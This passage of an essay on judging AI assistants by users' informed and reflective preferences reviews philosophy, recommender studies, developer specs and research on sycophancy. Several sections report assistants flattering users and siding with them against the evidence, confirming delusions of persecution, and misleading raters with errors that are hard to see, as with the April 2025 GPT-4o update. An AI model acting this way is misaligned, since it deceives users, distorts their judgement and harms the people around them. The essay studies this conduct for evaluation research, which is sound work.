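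Both models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and belong to an earlier generation, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. But the risk to an evaluation doesn't depend on the exact figures. Suppose two systems each get half their programs right, and raters approve 80% of correct programs. If raters also accept 29.6% of one system's wrong programs and 47.9% of the other's, their approval rates will be about 55% and 64%. The second system will appear 9 points better only because its mistakes are harder to see.

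### Helping raters judge better

Wen and colleagues treat the verdict of several experts working without a time limit as close to the truth, but too expensive to collect on a large scale. Evaluators therefore need something between this kind of expert review and a quick vote.

**More time** is the simplest change. It would probably have helped with the passages, which few people could read properly in three minutes. But one of the question-answering models was trained using judgements of arguments that people had made without a time limit, and it still misled evaluators. This is weak evidence against giving raters more time, because the training relied on another model to predict those people's judgements, and its predictions may have been poor. Extra time also helps little if a rater has nothing to check the answer against.

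**Checking sources** means that the rater, or a separate checker, opens the document an answer cites and looks for the claim. This would expose invented statistics but might not catch selective quotation, which caused trouble even for evaluators who compared the argument with the passage. The checker has to confirm that the quoted words appear in the source and judge whether the source as a whole supports the claim.

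Expert raters have knowledge that others would need hours to acquire, but they also have an expert's tastes. An accountant asked which answer about tax she prefers may pick the short technical one, as the fully informed self would. Following Railton, the evaluator should ask which answer she would want a confused first-time filer to receive. She is still guessing what somebody else wants, and Rosati's doubt about authority applies more strongly to a stranger than to an improved version of oneself. It would usually be better to have experts establish the facts and let users choose between the answers.

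**Written critiques** point out possible faults before the rater decides. People can write them, but language models can too, which makes them practical for large evaluations. In debate, a related method, models argue for opposing answers. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and named Saunders and colleagues (2022) as an exception. A confident critique of a correct answer can mislead a rater as easily as a confident wrong answer can, so an evaluator should include some flawless answers and count how often the critique turns people against them.

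**Disclosing errors** informs the rater most, because the rater learns what a checker has confirmed and doesn't have to judge whether an alleged error is real. But Railton warns that giving someone information can disturb the preferences an observer hopes to measure. A list of mistakes may make a rater suspicious of everything else in the answer, or make the answer with the longer list look worse than it is. For example, if a detailed reply makes 30 factual claims and gets 3 wrong, while a brief one makes 5 and gets 1 wrong, the detailed reply has more errors but a lower error rate (10% against 20%). The disclosure should cover both answers in equal depth and include what was right and how serious each error is.

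An evaluator can test the effect of any of these aids by randomly assigning raters to see the same pair of answers with or without it. The groups then differ only in the information they have and the time they spend, and a third group with extra time but no aid would separate the effects of information and time. Asking the same people before and after they see the aid shows who changed their mind, but some will stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

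### What information cannot settle

The graduate students who fact-checked Arena answers for Chiang and colleagues still disagreed in 10% to 21% of contests. Some of this disagreement may have come from mistakes in checking, but people who know the same things can also want different answers.

Tone is the clearest case of informed people wanting different things. Two patients may both understand that a treatment works for one person in four, but one may want an assistant to say so bluntly and the other gently. Novelists may also differ over candour, such as whether they want to hear every weakness of a first draft before finishing it. Some disagreement about risk comes from circumstances. A repair that works 80% of the time is a better bet for someone who can afford a new laptop if it fails than for someone who can't. Railton's advisor takes this into account, because she puts herself in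 the position of the actual person. But two people with the same savings and the same need for a laptop may still feel differently about a one-in-five chance of wasting $150.

Railton's theory allows for this, because he expects people's interests to be alike only to the extent that they and their situations are alike. An evaluator who has given raters the facts should therefore report the disagreement that remains, and perhaps look for groups who want different things, rather than treat the minority as misinformed.

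Being informed doesn't make a preference admirable either. Someone could know everything relevant and still want an assistant to write cruel jokes about her colleagues. Railton accepts that some people's informed interests may be repulsive, and he would rather call such desires morally bad than deny that they could be part of anyone's good. The person who wants the jokes might also wish she didn't enjoy them, and learning more about the jokes may not settle which desire she should act on.

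## Reflective endorsement: which of their preferences people stand behind

A person reflectively endorses a preference when she examines it, considers how it fits with her other values and still stands behind it. A smoker can know every relevant fact about cigarettes and want one, yet wish she didn't. More information won't help her, because she objects to the want itself.

Users of AI assistants can be in the smoker's position. A student who has an assistant write his essays may know exactly what he is failing to learn, and wish that he asked for help with the argument instead. He would make the same choice if he were given more facts and asked again. To find out about his wish, an evaluator has to change the reflection procedure (*r* in the common notation) and hold the information (*I*) fixed.

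### Desires about desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He was most interested in second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats drug addicts might have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

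Frankfurt describes three addicts who all crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. All three could behave identically. Three people who talk to a companion chatbot until two every morning could differ in the same way, and an evaluator would have to ask them to tell them apart. The evaluator's questionnaire should also let people say that they have never thought about it, because otherwise someone like the wanton will probably pick an answer at random.

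Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a man wants to smoke and also wants not to want to, his two desires conflict, and calling one of them "higher" doesn't explain why it should count as what he really wants. He may have acquired the second-order desire only because a relative kept nagging him. If that desire needs support from a third-order desire, the third will need support too. Frankfurt answered in a 1987 essay by comparing reflection to checking a sum. A person could keep checking her arithmetic forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same total.

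Watson himself proposed looking at what people value. A squash player who has just lost badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent with the racquet without thinking it worth doing. He can disown the urge without consulting his desires about his desires. Watson later conceded that this doesn't cover every case, because people sometimes happily commit themselves to things they don't think best.

An evaluator following Frankfurt would ask whether the user is glad to want what they want from an assistant. One following Watson would ask what the user thinks is worth getting from an assistant, and then whether the response provides it. Reflective endorsement involves both questions, but Watson's objection is a good reason not to treat the answer to Frankfurt's question as final on its own.

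### Considered preferences

Writers on recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, often use a looser idea. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with enough information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

Each condition removes a different obstacle. Information helps the customer whom a chatbot has misled about a television, options help the employee whose firm has blocked every assistant but one, and self-control is meant to help the smoker. But none of the three requires people to examine what they want, and a very disciplined person can pursue a goal for years without questioning it. The self-control condition also assumes part of the answer, because self-control means acting on the right one of two conflicting desires, and somebody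 must already have decided which one is right.

Lazar and colleagues add that some values can't appear in individual choices. A person may want public debate to support democracy, but she can't express that wish by clicking on items in a feed. They propose, but do not test, recommenders built on language models, which could keep a plain-language description of a user's values, discuss it with her and let her correct it. They discuss the objections that language models have not yet been shown to track one person's values stably over time, and that users may prefer a feed that requires nothing of them.

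### Asking what people would ideally want

The easiest way to find out which preferences people endorse is to ask them. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built and tested a recommender based on such answers. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each post, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read the article and how much they would ideally want to. They also indicated how inclined they were to read it now or save it for later. Using the responses to 42 of the posts, the researchers trained one set of models to predict a person's actual preferences among the other ten articles and another to predict their ideal preferences.

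In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the same 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Depending on their group, they got the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the predictions of actual and ideal preferences pointed to different articles. If the three groups were equal in size, roughly four in ten of those who got a personalised recommendation would have been recommended the same article under either prediction.

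| Measure (out of 7 unless stated) | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
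| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month (any amount) | 1.84 | 2.19 |

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less than the "actual" ones but felt better off for having read them. The data supported 10 of the 11 predictions that Khambatta and colleagues had registered in advance. The unsupported prediction was that people would say they were more likely to read similar articles in future after an "actual" recommendation.

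The benefits for users look larger than the benefits for companies. The reported test statistics imply that people's sense of being better off after reading rose by about 0.37 standard deviations, while their intention to use the service again rose by less than 0.1, and nobody actually paid for it.

The figures for choosing the article also need some care. People chose between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten, and 60% of those offered an "ideal" article chose the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This sensibly stopped the ratings from coming only from willing readers, and the results were similar for those who had chosen the article and those who hadn't. In a real service, though, most people offered such an article might never open it.

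A bigger doubt is what participants took "ideally" to mean. One person may have read it as "if I had more time", another as "if I were more disciplined" and a third as "if I were the person my family expects me to be". Participants did not have to examine their answers, so the study measured quick reports of ideals rather than endorsement after scrutiny.

The outcomes, like the ideal preferences, were self-reported. The "ideal" models tended to favour articles such as personal finance tips, while the "actual" ones favoured a paternity scandal. Someone who regards finance tips as worthy reading may say that she would ideally read them, and afterwards that they made her better off, whether or not she learned anything. Checking a month later whether she had handled her money differently would help to distinguish a real benefit from her belief that such articles are worth reading.

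### Reflecting before rating

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is one way to get people to examine their opinions before they give them. A random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts and then answer the survey again. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method to ask people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave.

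Participants learn new facts and hear other people's views while they reflect. This is a drawback for an evaluator, because any of the three could be the reason they change their minds.

An experiment can isolate the effect of reflection by randomly assigning people to three groups. Everyone would see the same two responses and the same facts. The first group would choose a response immediately, the second after ten minutes on an unrelated puzzle, and the third after ten minutes of writing about what they want from an assistant in that situation and why. Any systematic difference between the second and third groups would be due to reflection rather than delay.

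The comparison groups are essential because people change their answers even without a reflection exercise. In the small study of ChatGPT users' own past queries, about a third of choices changed without one, so a similar figure after reflection would by itself be little evidence that reflection caused the changes.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether reflection helps a model predict people's judgements. A language model led each participant through a conversation in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted from it. A second model used the conversation to predict the same person's judgements of new examples. In studies with 30 participants, this model was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective conversation. What people say while reflecting seems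 to help predict their judgements, but predictive accuracy can't show whether they would still stand behind those judgements a month later.

### Eliciting the values behind a choice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) take an approach closer to Watson's. They distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms, and try to find out what a person pays attention to when making a good choice.

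In Moral Graph Elicitation, a participant reads a message that someone might send to a chatbot and says how the chatbot should respond. An AI interviewer then asks the participant to explain the answer. For example, if the participant says the chatbot should tell a struggling parent to be stricter, the interviewer might ask what strictness would achieve and how the parent could tell whether it was working. The result is a "values card", a short description of what to attend to in that situation.

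Participants then compare cards by reading about a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and judging whether that person has become wiser. The answers form a "moral graph", in which each link records that people considered one card wiser than another in a given context. For example, a link from obedience to understanding in the case of a misbehaving child would not show that understanding is also wiser than obedience for soldiers.

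The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages, one of them a request for advice about abortion. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone deciding in advance who counted as an expert. Mill's competent-judges test also relies on people with experience.

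High satisfaction on such divisive subjects is encouraging, but people can be satisfied with a friendly interview that has misunderstood them. Participants also judged whether somebody else had become wiser, so a participant could agree that a person who moves from strictness to patience has become wiser and still want strict advice for her own family. And a moral graph doesn't score responses by itself. An evaluator would need a person or a model to judge how well each response fits the wisest cards, and those judgements would need their own tests of reliability and validity.

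### Whether reflection settles on anything

John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their particular judgements until the two agree. A person might not reach the same equilibrium twice. The woman who quarrelled with her friend might conclude that an assistant should take her side if she started from the value of loyalty, but that it should challenge her if she started from honesty.

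Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make a deeper criticism in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists tend to treat inconsistent choices as errors, and whatever is left after removing them as the person's true preferences. This makes sense only if each person has an inner, consistent chooser whose plans are disrupted by human psychology, and they see no psychological evidence of one. A cafeteria customer might take the cake when it comes first on the counter, and the fruit when that comes first. She knows what both are and hasn't reasoned badly, but there may be no fact about which she really prefers. The criticism applies directly to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, which treats the forward-looking system 2 as such a chooser.

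Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. A customer who takes the cake because she wrongly thinks it contains no nuts has made a mistake under any theory. His argument is convincing for false beliefs, but it doesn't help with a customer whose choice depends on the order of the food on the counter.

Evaluators can defend reflective endorsement against the criticism without claiming that reflection uncovers an existing preference. The customer may form her preference only when someone asks her to think about it. This constructed preference can still carry weight because she reached it by considering her reasons, much as a promise can bind someone although it didn't exist until she made it. But evaluators then have to report which reflection procedure they used and find out whether another would have produced a different answer.

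Suppose 100 people compare assistants A and B after two exercises on different days. One exercise starts from the qualities they value in a friend and the other from advice they regret taking. If 55 choose A both times, 25 choose B both times and 20 switch, A has a majority after either exercise. If the numbers are 40, 30 and 30, A's share could be anywhere from 40% to 70% depending on the exercise, so the evaluator shouldn't declare a winner from one exercise alone.

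Sugden has argued elsewhere, more radically, that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. An evaluator who agreed would ask how easily a user can get blunt criticism from an assistant today and gentle criticism tomorrow, instead of trying to work out which preference counts.

### Flattering answers

People also describe themselves as better than they are. When asked what they would ideally read, they may name what a thoughtful person would read. Such statements can predict little about what people will do. Almost none of the employees who planned to save more within two months did so.

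Failing to live up to an ideal doesn't prove that it is insincere, since an unwilling addict wants to stop and still takes the drug. Evaluators need to distinguish the ideals people hold from those they report to make a good impression. Anonymous questionnaires help a little. Questions about trade-offs probably help more, such as whether a student would accept a lower mark this term to write his own essays.

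The best evidence comes from people who give something up to restrict their own later choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some of its customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% of those offered the account opened one. These customers acted on their long-term preference, so it can't be dismissed as cheap talk.

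A developer could try something similar by letting students choose, for a month at a time, an assistant that gives hints instead of finished essays. The share who choose this setting, and who renew it after a month, would be much harder to inflate than answers about ideals. Some students may hold the ideal but decline because they might need a finished essay in an emergency, so the share would understate how many endorse being taught. A questionnaire would probably overstate it.

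### Who steers the reflection

An evaluator's choice of questions can influence the verdict. "Do you want to depend on a machine for this?" and "Do you want to save your energy for things you care about more?" could both introduce the same reflection exercise, but they lead people towards opposite conclusions. Using both, in random order, would show how much the framing matters. Some people, after thinking it over, will stand by a simple pleasure such as an hour of celebrity gossip. If nobody in a large sample does, the evaluator should suspect that the questions are biased against such pleasures.

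Asking people to reflect isn't paternalistic, but acting on their answers against someone's present wishes can be. Suppose most students say on reflection that they would rather learn than receive finished essays, and a developer responds by releasing an assistant that refuses to write essays. The developer has then imposed the majority's ideal on any student who has thought about it and disagrees. Khambatta and colleagues see personalisation as a way to avoid this. Public policies that nudge people towards better choices usually need an official to decide what is better, whereas their recommender aimed at each reader's own ideals. This removes the official, but the recommender still relies on a prediction about the reader, which can be wrong.

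The assistant under evaluation may also have changed the values people use to judge it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how people adapt their wants to what they can get. Someone who has talked to a flattering companion for a year may sincerely come to value constant reassurance, and so endorse the companion for providing it. Not every such change is a distortion, because good teachers change their students' values too. One possible test is whether the person would accept how the change came about if she understood it, but this requires more reflection from someone whose reflection is in doubt.

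Evaluators can do more about this before the study than after it. They can record people's values before anyone uses system A or B, randomly assign each person to one system, and later have everyone judge responses from both. If 70% of A's users then prefer A's responses and 70% of B's users prefer B's, each developer could survey only its own users and report that most prefer its system, even though the two groups combined would be evenly split. Evaluators could use the earlier record to see which group's values had changed and in which direction.

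The evaluator must also choose the interviewer carefully. A language model makes long interviews affordable, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, but it may lead people towards its own way of describing their values. Letting an assistant interview users about whether they endorse it would be unwise. Fixed written questions are duller but less likely to lead people, and comparing answers from the two methods on a sample of users would show whether the interviewer influenced them.

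### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Two leading developers have published accounts of how they want their models to respond when what users want now differs from what they would endorse on reflection.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. It covers users' immediate desires, their deeper goals, the standards they leave unstated, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their wellbeing, including long-term flourishing. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so giving it to her is fine, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it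 cares about her having other sources of support.

Anthropic also wants to avoid paternalism, and suggests that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. This general standard is a reasonable default when Claude knows little about a user, but an individual might reach a different conclusion on reflection.

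On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage on reflection in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to the passage, a model that optimises for immediate approval fails users in situations they didn't foresee, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It may raise these points, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

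The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. By this standard, the assistant that drafted the woman's cold message about the birthday dinner should probably have asked her whether her friend might have had a reason for missing it. It would still be up to her whether to send the message.

In another example, a user tells ChatGPT to stop her ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it for a chocolate lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, as the French technology site Clubic explains in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, ChatGPT should check with her and place the order if she confirms the exception. It should order cupcakes for her child's class without asking. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, as the savers in the Philippines did. OpenAI's rule prevents ChatGPT from enforcing an outdated instruction, but it gives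 the unwilling addict little more than a reminder.

Both documents state aims, and neither is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The two aims would also need different tests. An evaluator could score much of OpenAI's standard from the transcript alone, by checking whether the assistant mentioned a likely regret and then left the decision to the user. Anthropic's standard for reliance depends on the user's own verdict on reflection, so the evaluator would have to go back to people who rely on Claude and ask them to think about that reliance, which is difficult to do well.

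## A hard case: answers that agree with the user

An assistant that agrees with a user usually pleases her at once, whether or not she is glad of it later. Agreement is sycophancy only when it goes beyond what the facts or her interests support. The woman whose friend missed her birthday dinner may well have had good reason to be hurt, and an assistant that told her so would not necessarily be flattering her.

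Deference is a related case, in which the user hands the judgement over to the AI. She might ask whether her friend is a bad person and accept the answer, or ask what to write to him and send it unchanged. People may enjoy handing over a decision and later regret it, or they may be content to have someone else decide.

Researchers have known for some time that ratings favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of task, then examined the human preference data that developers use for training to look for a cause. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and models trained to predict human preferences sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The paper dealt mainly with checkable claims. Later work has studied advice, where there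 is often nothing to check the answer against.

### How often models take the user's side

The largest study of agreement in personal advice appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for advice, each paired with an answer from a professional columnist or a popular answer from the discussion site Reddit
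- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, all of them cases where the readers blamed the poster
- 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful that the writer had done or might do, such as lying about having sent documents.

A language model labelled each reply as explicitly approving of what the user had done or planned, explicitly disapproving, or neither. The endorsement rate is the number of approving replies divided by the number that either approved or disapproved. The tested models sided with 51% of the posters whom Reddit had blamed and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

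The headline result is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. AP repeated that wording. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user's view, and The Decoder also gave the figure as a percentage.

The 49% figure makes sense only in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) included the counts for the advice questions in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. People endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the replies that took a position. A rate 49% higher would be about 58%, but the models' rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3%. Their average was about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate. The 49 may be an average of the results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47), although the harmful statements had no human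 replies to compare with.

The gap arises partly because the models approved about twice as often as people did, but more because they hardly ever objected. Most replies in the same counts took no explicit position, and the endorsement rate leaves those out. When they are included, people explicitly approved in about 12% of replies and disapproved in 19%, while the models averaged roughly 25% and 3%.

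Popular answers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend would be, so they are a debatable standard. Cheng and colleagues report that the results held when they used online crowdworkers' judgements instead. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed AP to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

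### What agreement did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post. In one conflict, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had blamed the poster in every case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined behaviour. Those who read approval rated themselves more in the right than those who read disapproval, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points.

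The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. They told both to stay polite and empathic.

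| Measure | Effect of the agreeing version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

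These intervals imply that the quality ratings of the two versions differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and that people's belief that they were right differed by nearly two-thirds. An evaluator who collected only ratings would have put the agreeing version clearly ahead. People also said they were more willing to return to the agreeing version, but they made that prediction on the spot and nobody observed whether they came back, so it belongs with immediate approval rather than revealed behaviour.

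In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although the replies were the same. Participants who thought the reply came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. Advice can therefore influence users even when they give it a low rating.

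One weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral version, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left it out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. An alternative is to include a chatbot with no special instructions. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that did this by having one group of participants discuss gun control with GPT-4o.

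The other weakness is that nobody knows who was in the right in the real conflicts, whereas the imagined ones at least came with a verdict from Reddit users. The researchers asked for cases in which either side might have a reasonable argument. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and an assistant that made them more confident, or less inclined to apologise, may have served them well.

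### When users hand over their judgement

Experiments can show what agreement does, but not how often it matters outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. An assistant can contribute to each of these:

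- **Reality distortion** is the risk that the assistant leads the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
- **Value judgement distortion** is the risk that arises when she relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong, or whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion** is the risk that arises when she leaves decisions that involve her values to the assistant, such as what to write to a partner.

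The researchers mostly measured potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a model could rate every mild case as moderate and still pass.

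Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for each of the other two kinds was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. An evaluation made up mostly of coding requests would therefore contain few cases where this problem could arise.

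Sycophantic validation was the most common route to reality distortion, ahead of false precision and invented facts. In one group of conversations, the assistant repeatedly confirmed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally took an active part, either asking for confirmation and building on it, or asking for a script and returning for the next line.

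Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that this potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds, because a person who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

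The researchers checked whether users approve of such conversations by looking at a separate set that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, of all three kinds, had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. This fits the pattern in the experiments, but users were not randomly assigned to these conversations. People who like to defer to an assistant may also press thumbs-up more readily. The users who rate conversations are also a self-selected group.

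In a further test, the researchers wrote artificial requests and used a preference model to compare possible responses. Such a model predicts which response people would prefer, and can supply the reward in preference fine-tuning. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it still sometimes ranked the response with more potential for distortion higher. Adding honesty to the instructions for raters may therefore not be enough.

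Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which also supplied the conversations and the models that rated them. The company has an interest in the severe cases looking rare. But a finding that its users approve of potentially harmful conversations is unflattering, and the researchers published the instructions they gave the rating models, so others can try them on different data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

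On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version passed the company's tests but was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

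Before release, the new version looked good in OpenAI's standard automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The needless goodbyes that Love reactions produced in Meta's assistant were easy to see in the transcripts. Flattery is harder to spot in a single answer, because a compliment may be deserved. The expert testers could spot it more easily than ordinary users because they could compare the model's manner across many conversations and notice that everybody was getting the same praise.

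### Which of these users gave a considered judgement

Almost none of these users judged the answers in hindsight. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings immediately after the reply or conversation, when participants still didn't know that the researchers had fixed the model's opinion in advance. Users of the updated GPT-4o pressed feedback buttons as they went along. The few hundred users who expressed regret in the Claude conversations come closest to hindsight judgement, but they volunteered it, and users who were pleased with the result had less reason to report back.

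The case against sycophantic answers therefore rests mostly on harm, and the researchers inferred that users would disapprove of the answers if they could see the harm. In the experiments, participants became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. In the Claude study, the evidence of harm was a model's rating that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs or actions. OpenAI relied on its own judgement, made after public complaints.

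Users often disapprove, on reflection, of answers that led to harm, but not always. If the woman who sent the cold message loses her friend, she may decide that she is better off without him. He still received a cold message on a night when he was worried about a sick parent. However carefully she reflects, a measure of what she wants doesn't include the harm to him. An evaluator can reasonably mark an assistant down for harming other people, but should report that separately from the user's preferences.

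### The argument that approval is a poor measure

The case for distrusting the ratings starts from Cheng and colleagues' argument that people ask for advice partly to get an outside view that might correct their own. Agreement is useful for this only if the assistant would have disagreed with a user who was wrong.

Suppose half the people who describe a conflict to an assistant are in the right, and the assistant sides with 90% of them. Suppose it also sides with 51% of those in the wrong, the average rate the researchers found on the Reddit posts. Out of 200 people, it will side with 90 who are right and 51 who are wrong, so someone it agrees with has a 90/141 chance of being right, or about 64%. That is only slightly better than the 50% she started with. The agreeing version of GPT-4o had instructions to side with everybody, so its agreement left the chance at 50%. Participants who talked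 to it still came away much surer that they were right than those who met disapproval.

If participants had known about the instructions, they should have ignored the verdict. Their ratings probably depended in part on not knowing. They described the agreeing version as objective or unbiased about as often as they did the disapproving one (7% and 8% of their written comments). Agreement also had a stronger effect on people who believed the advice giver was more objective, in the experiment that measured this. An informed judgement would correct the mistaken belief that the advice was objective.

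Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that respondents to a Collective Intelligence Project survey said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. As with other stated ideals, people may want honest criticism in the abstract and still dislike it when they get it.

### The argument that people want agreement

Sharma and colleagues allow that their thumbs-up data could reflect "a robust human desire to defer" rather than a weakness of short-term preferences. The desire for validation may be robust too. Economists have argued that people get real satisfaction from thinking well of themselves, and a person who has just had an argument may want comfort more than an accurate verdict. She may value the assistant's support even though she knows it takes everyone's side.

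Deferring can also be sensible. Patients defer to doctors, and many people let a partner run the household finances. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't a problem in itself and that some people choose it freely. In their framework, it does harm only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values. By that standard, someone who hates writing messages and is happy with the ones an assistant drafts for her has lost nothing. Marking the assistant down for drafting them would be paternalistic.

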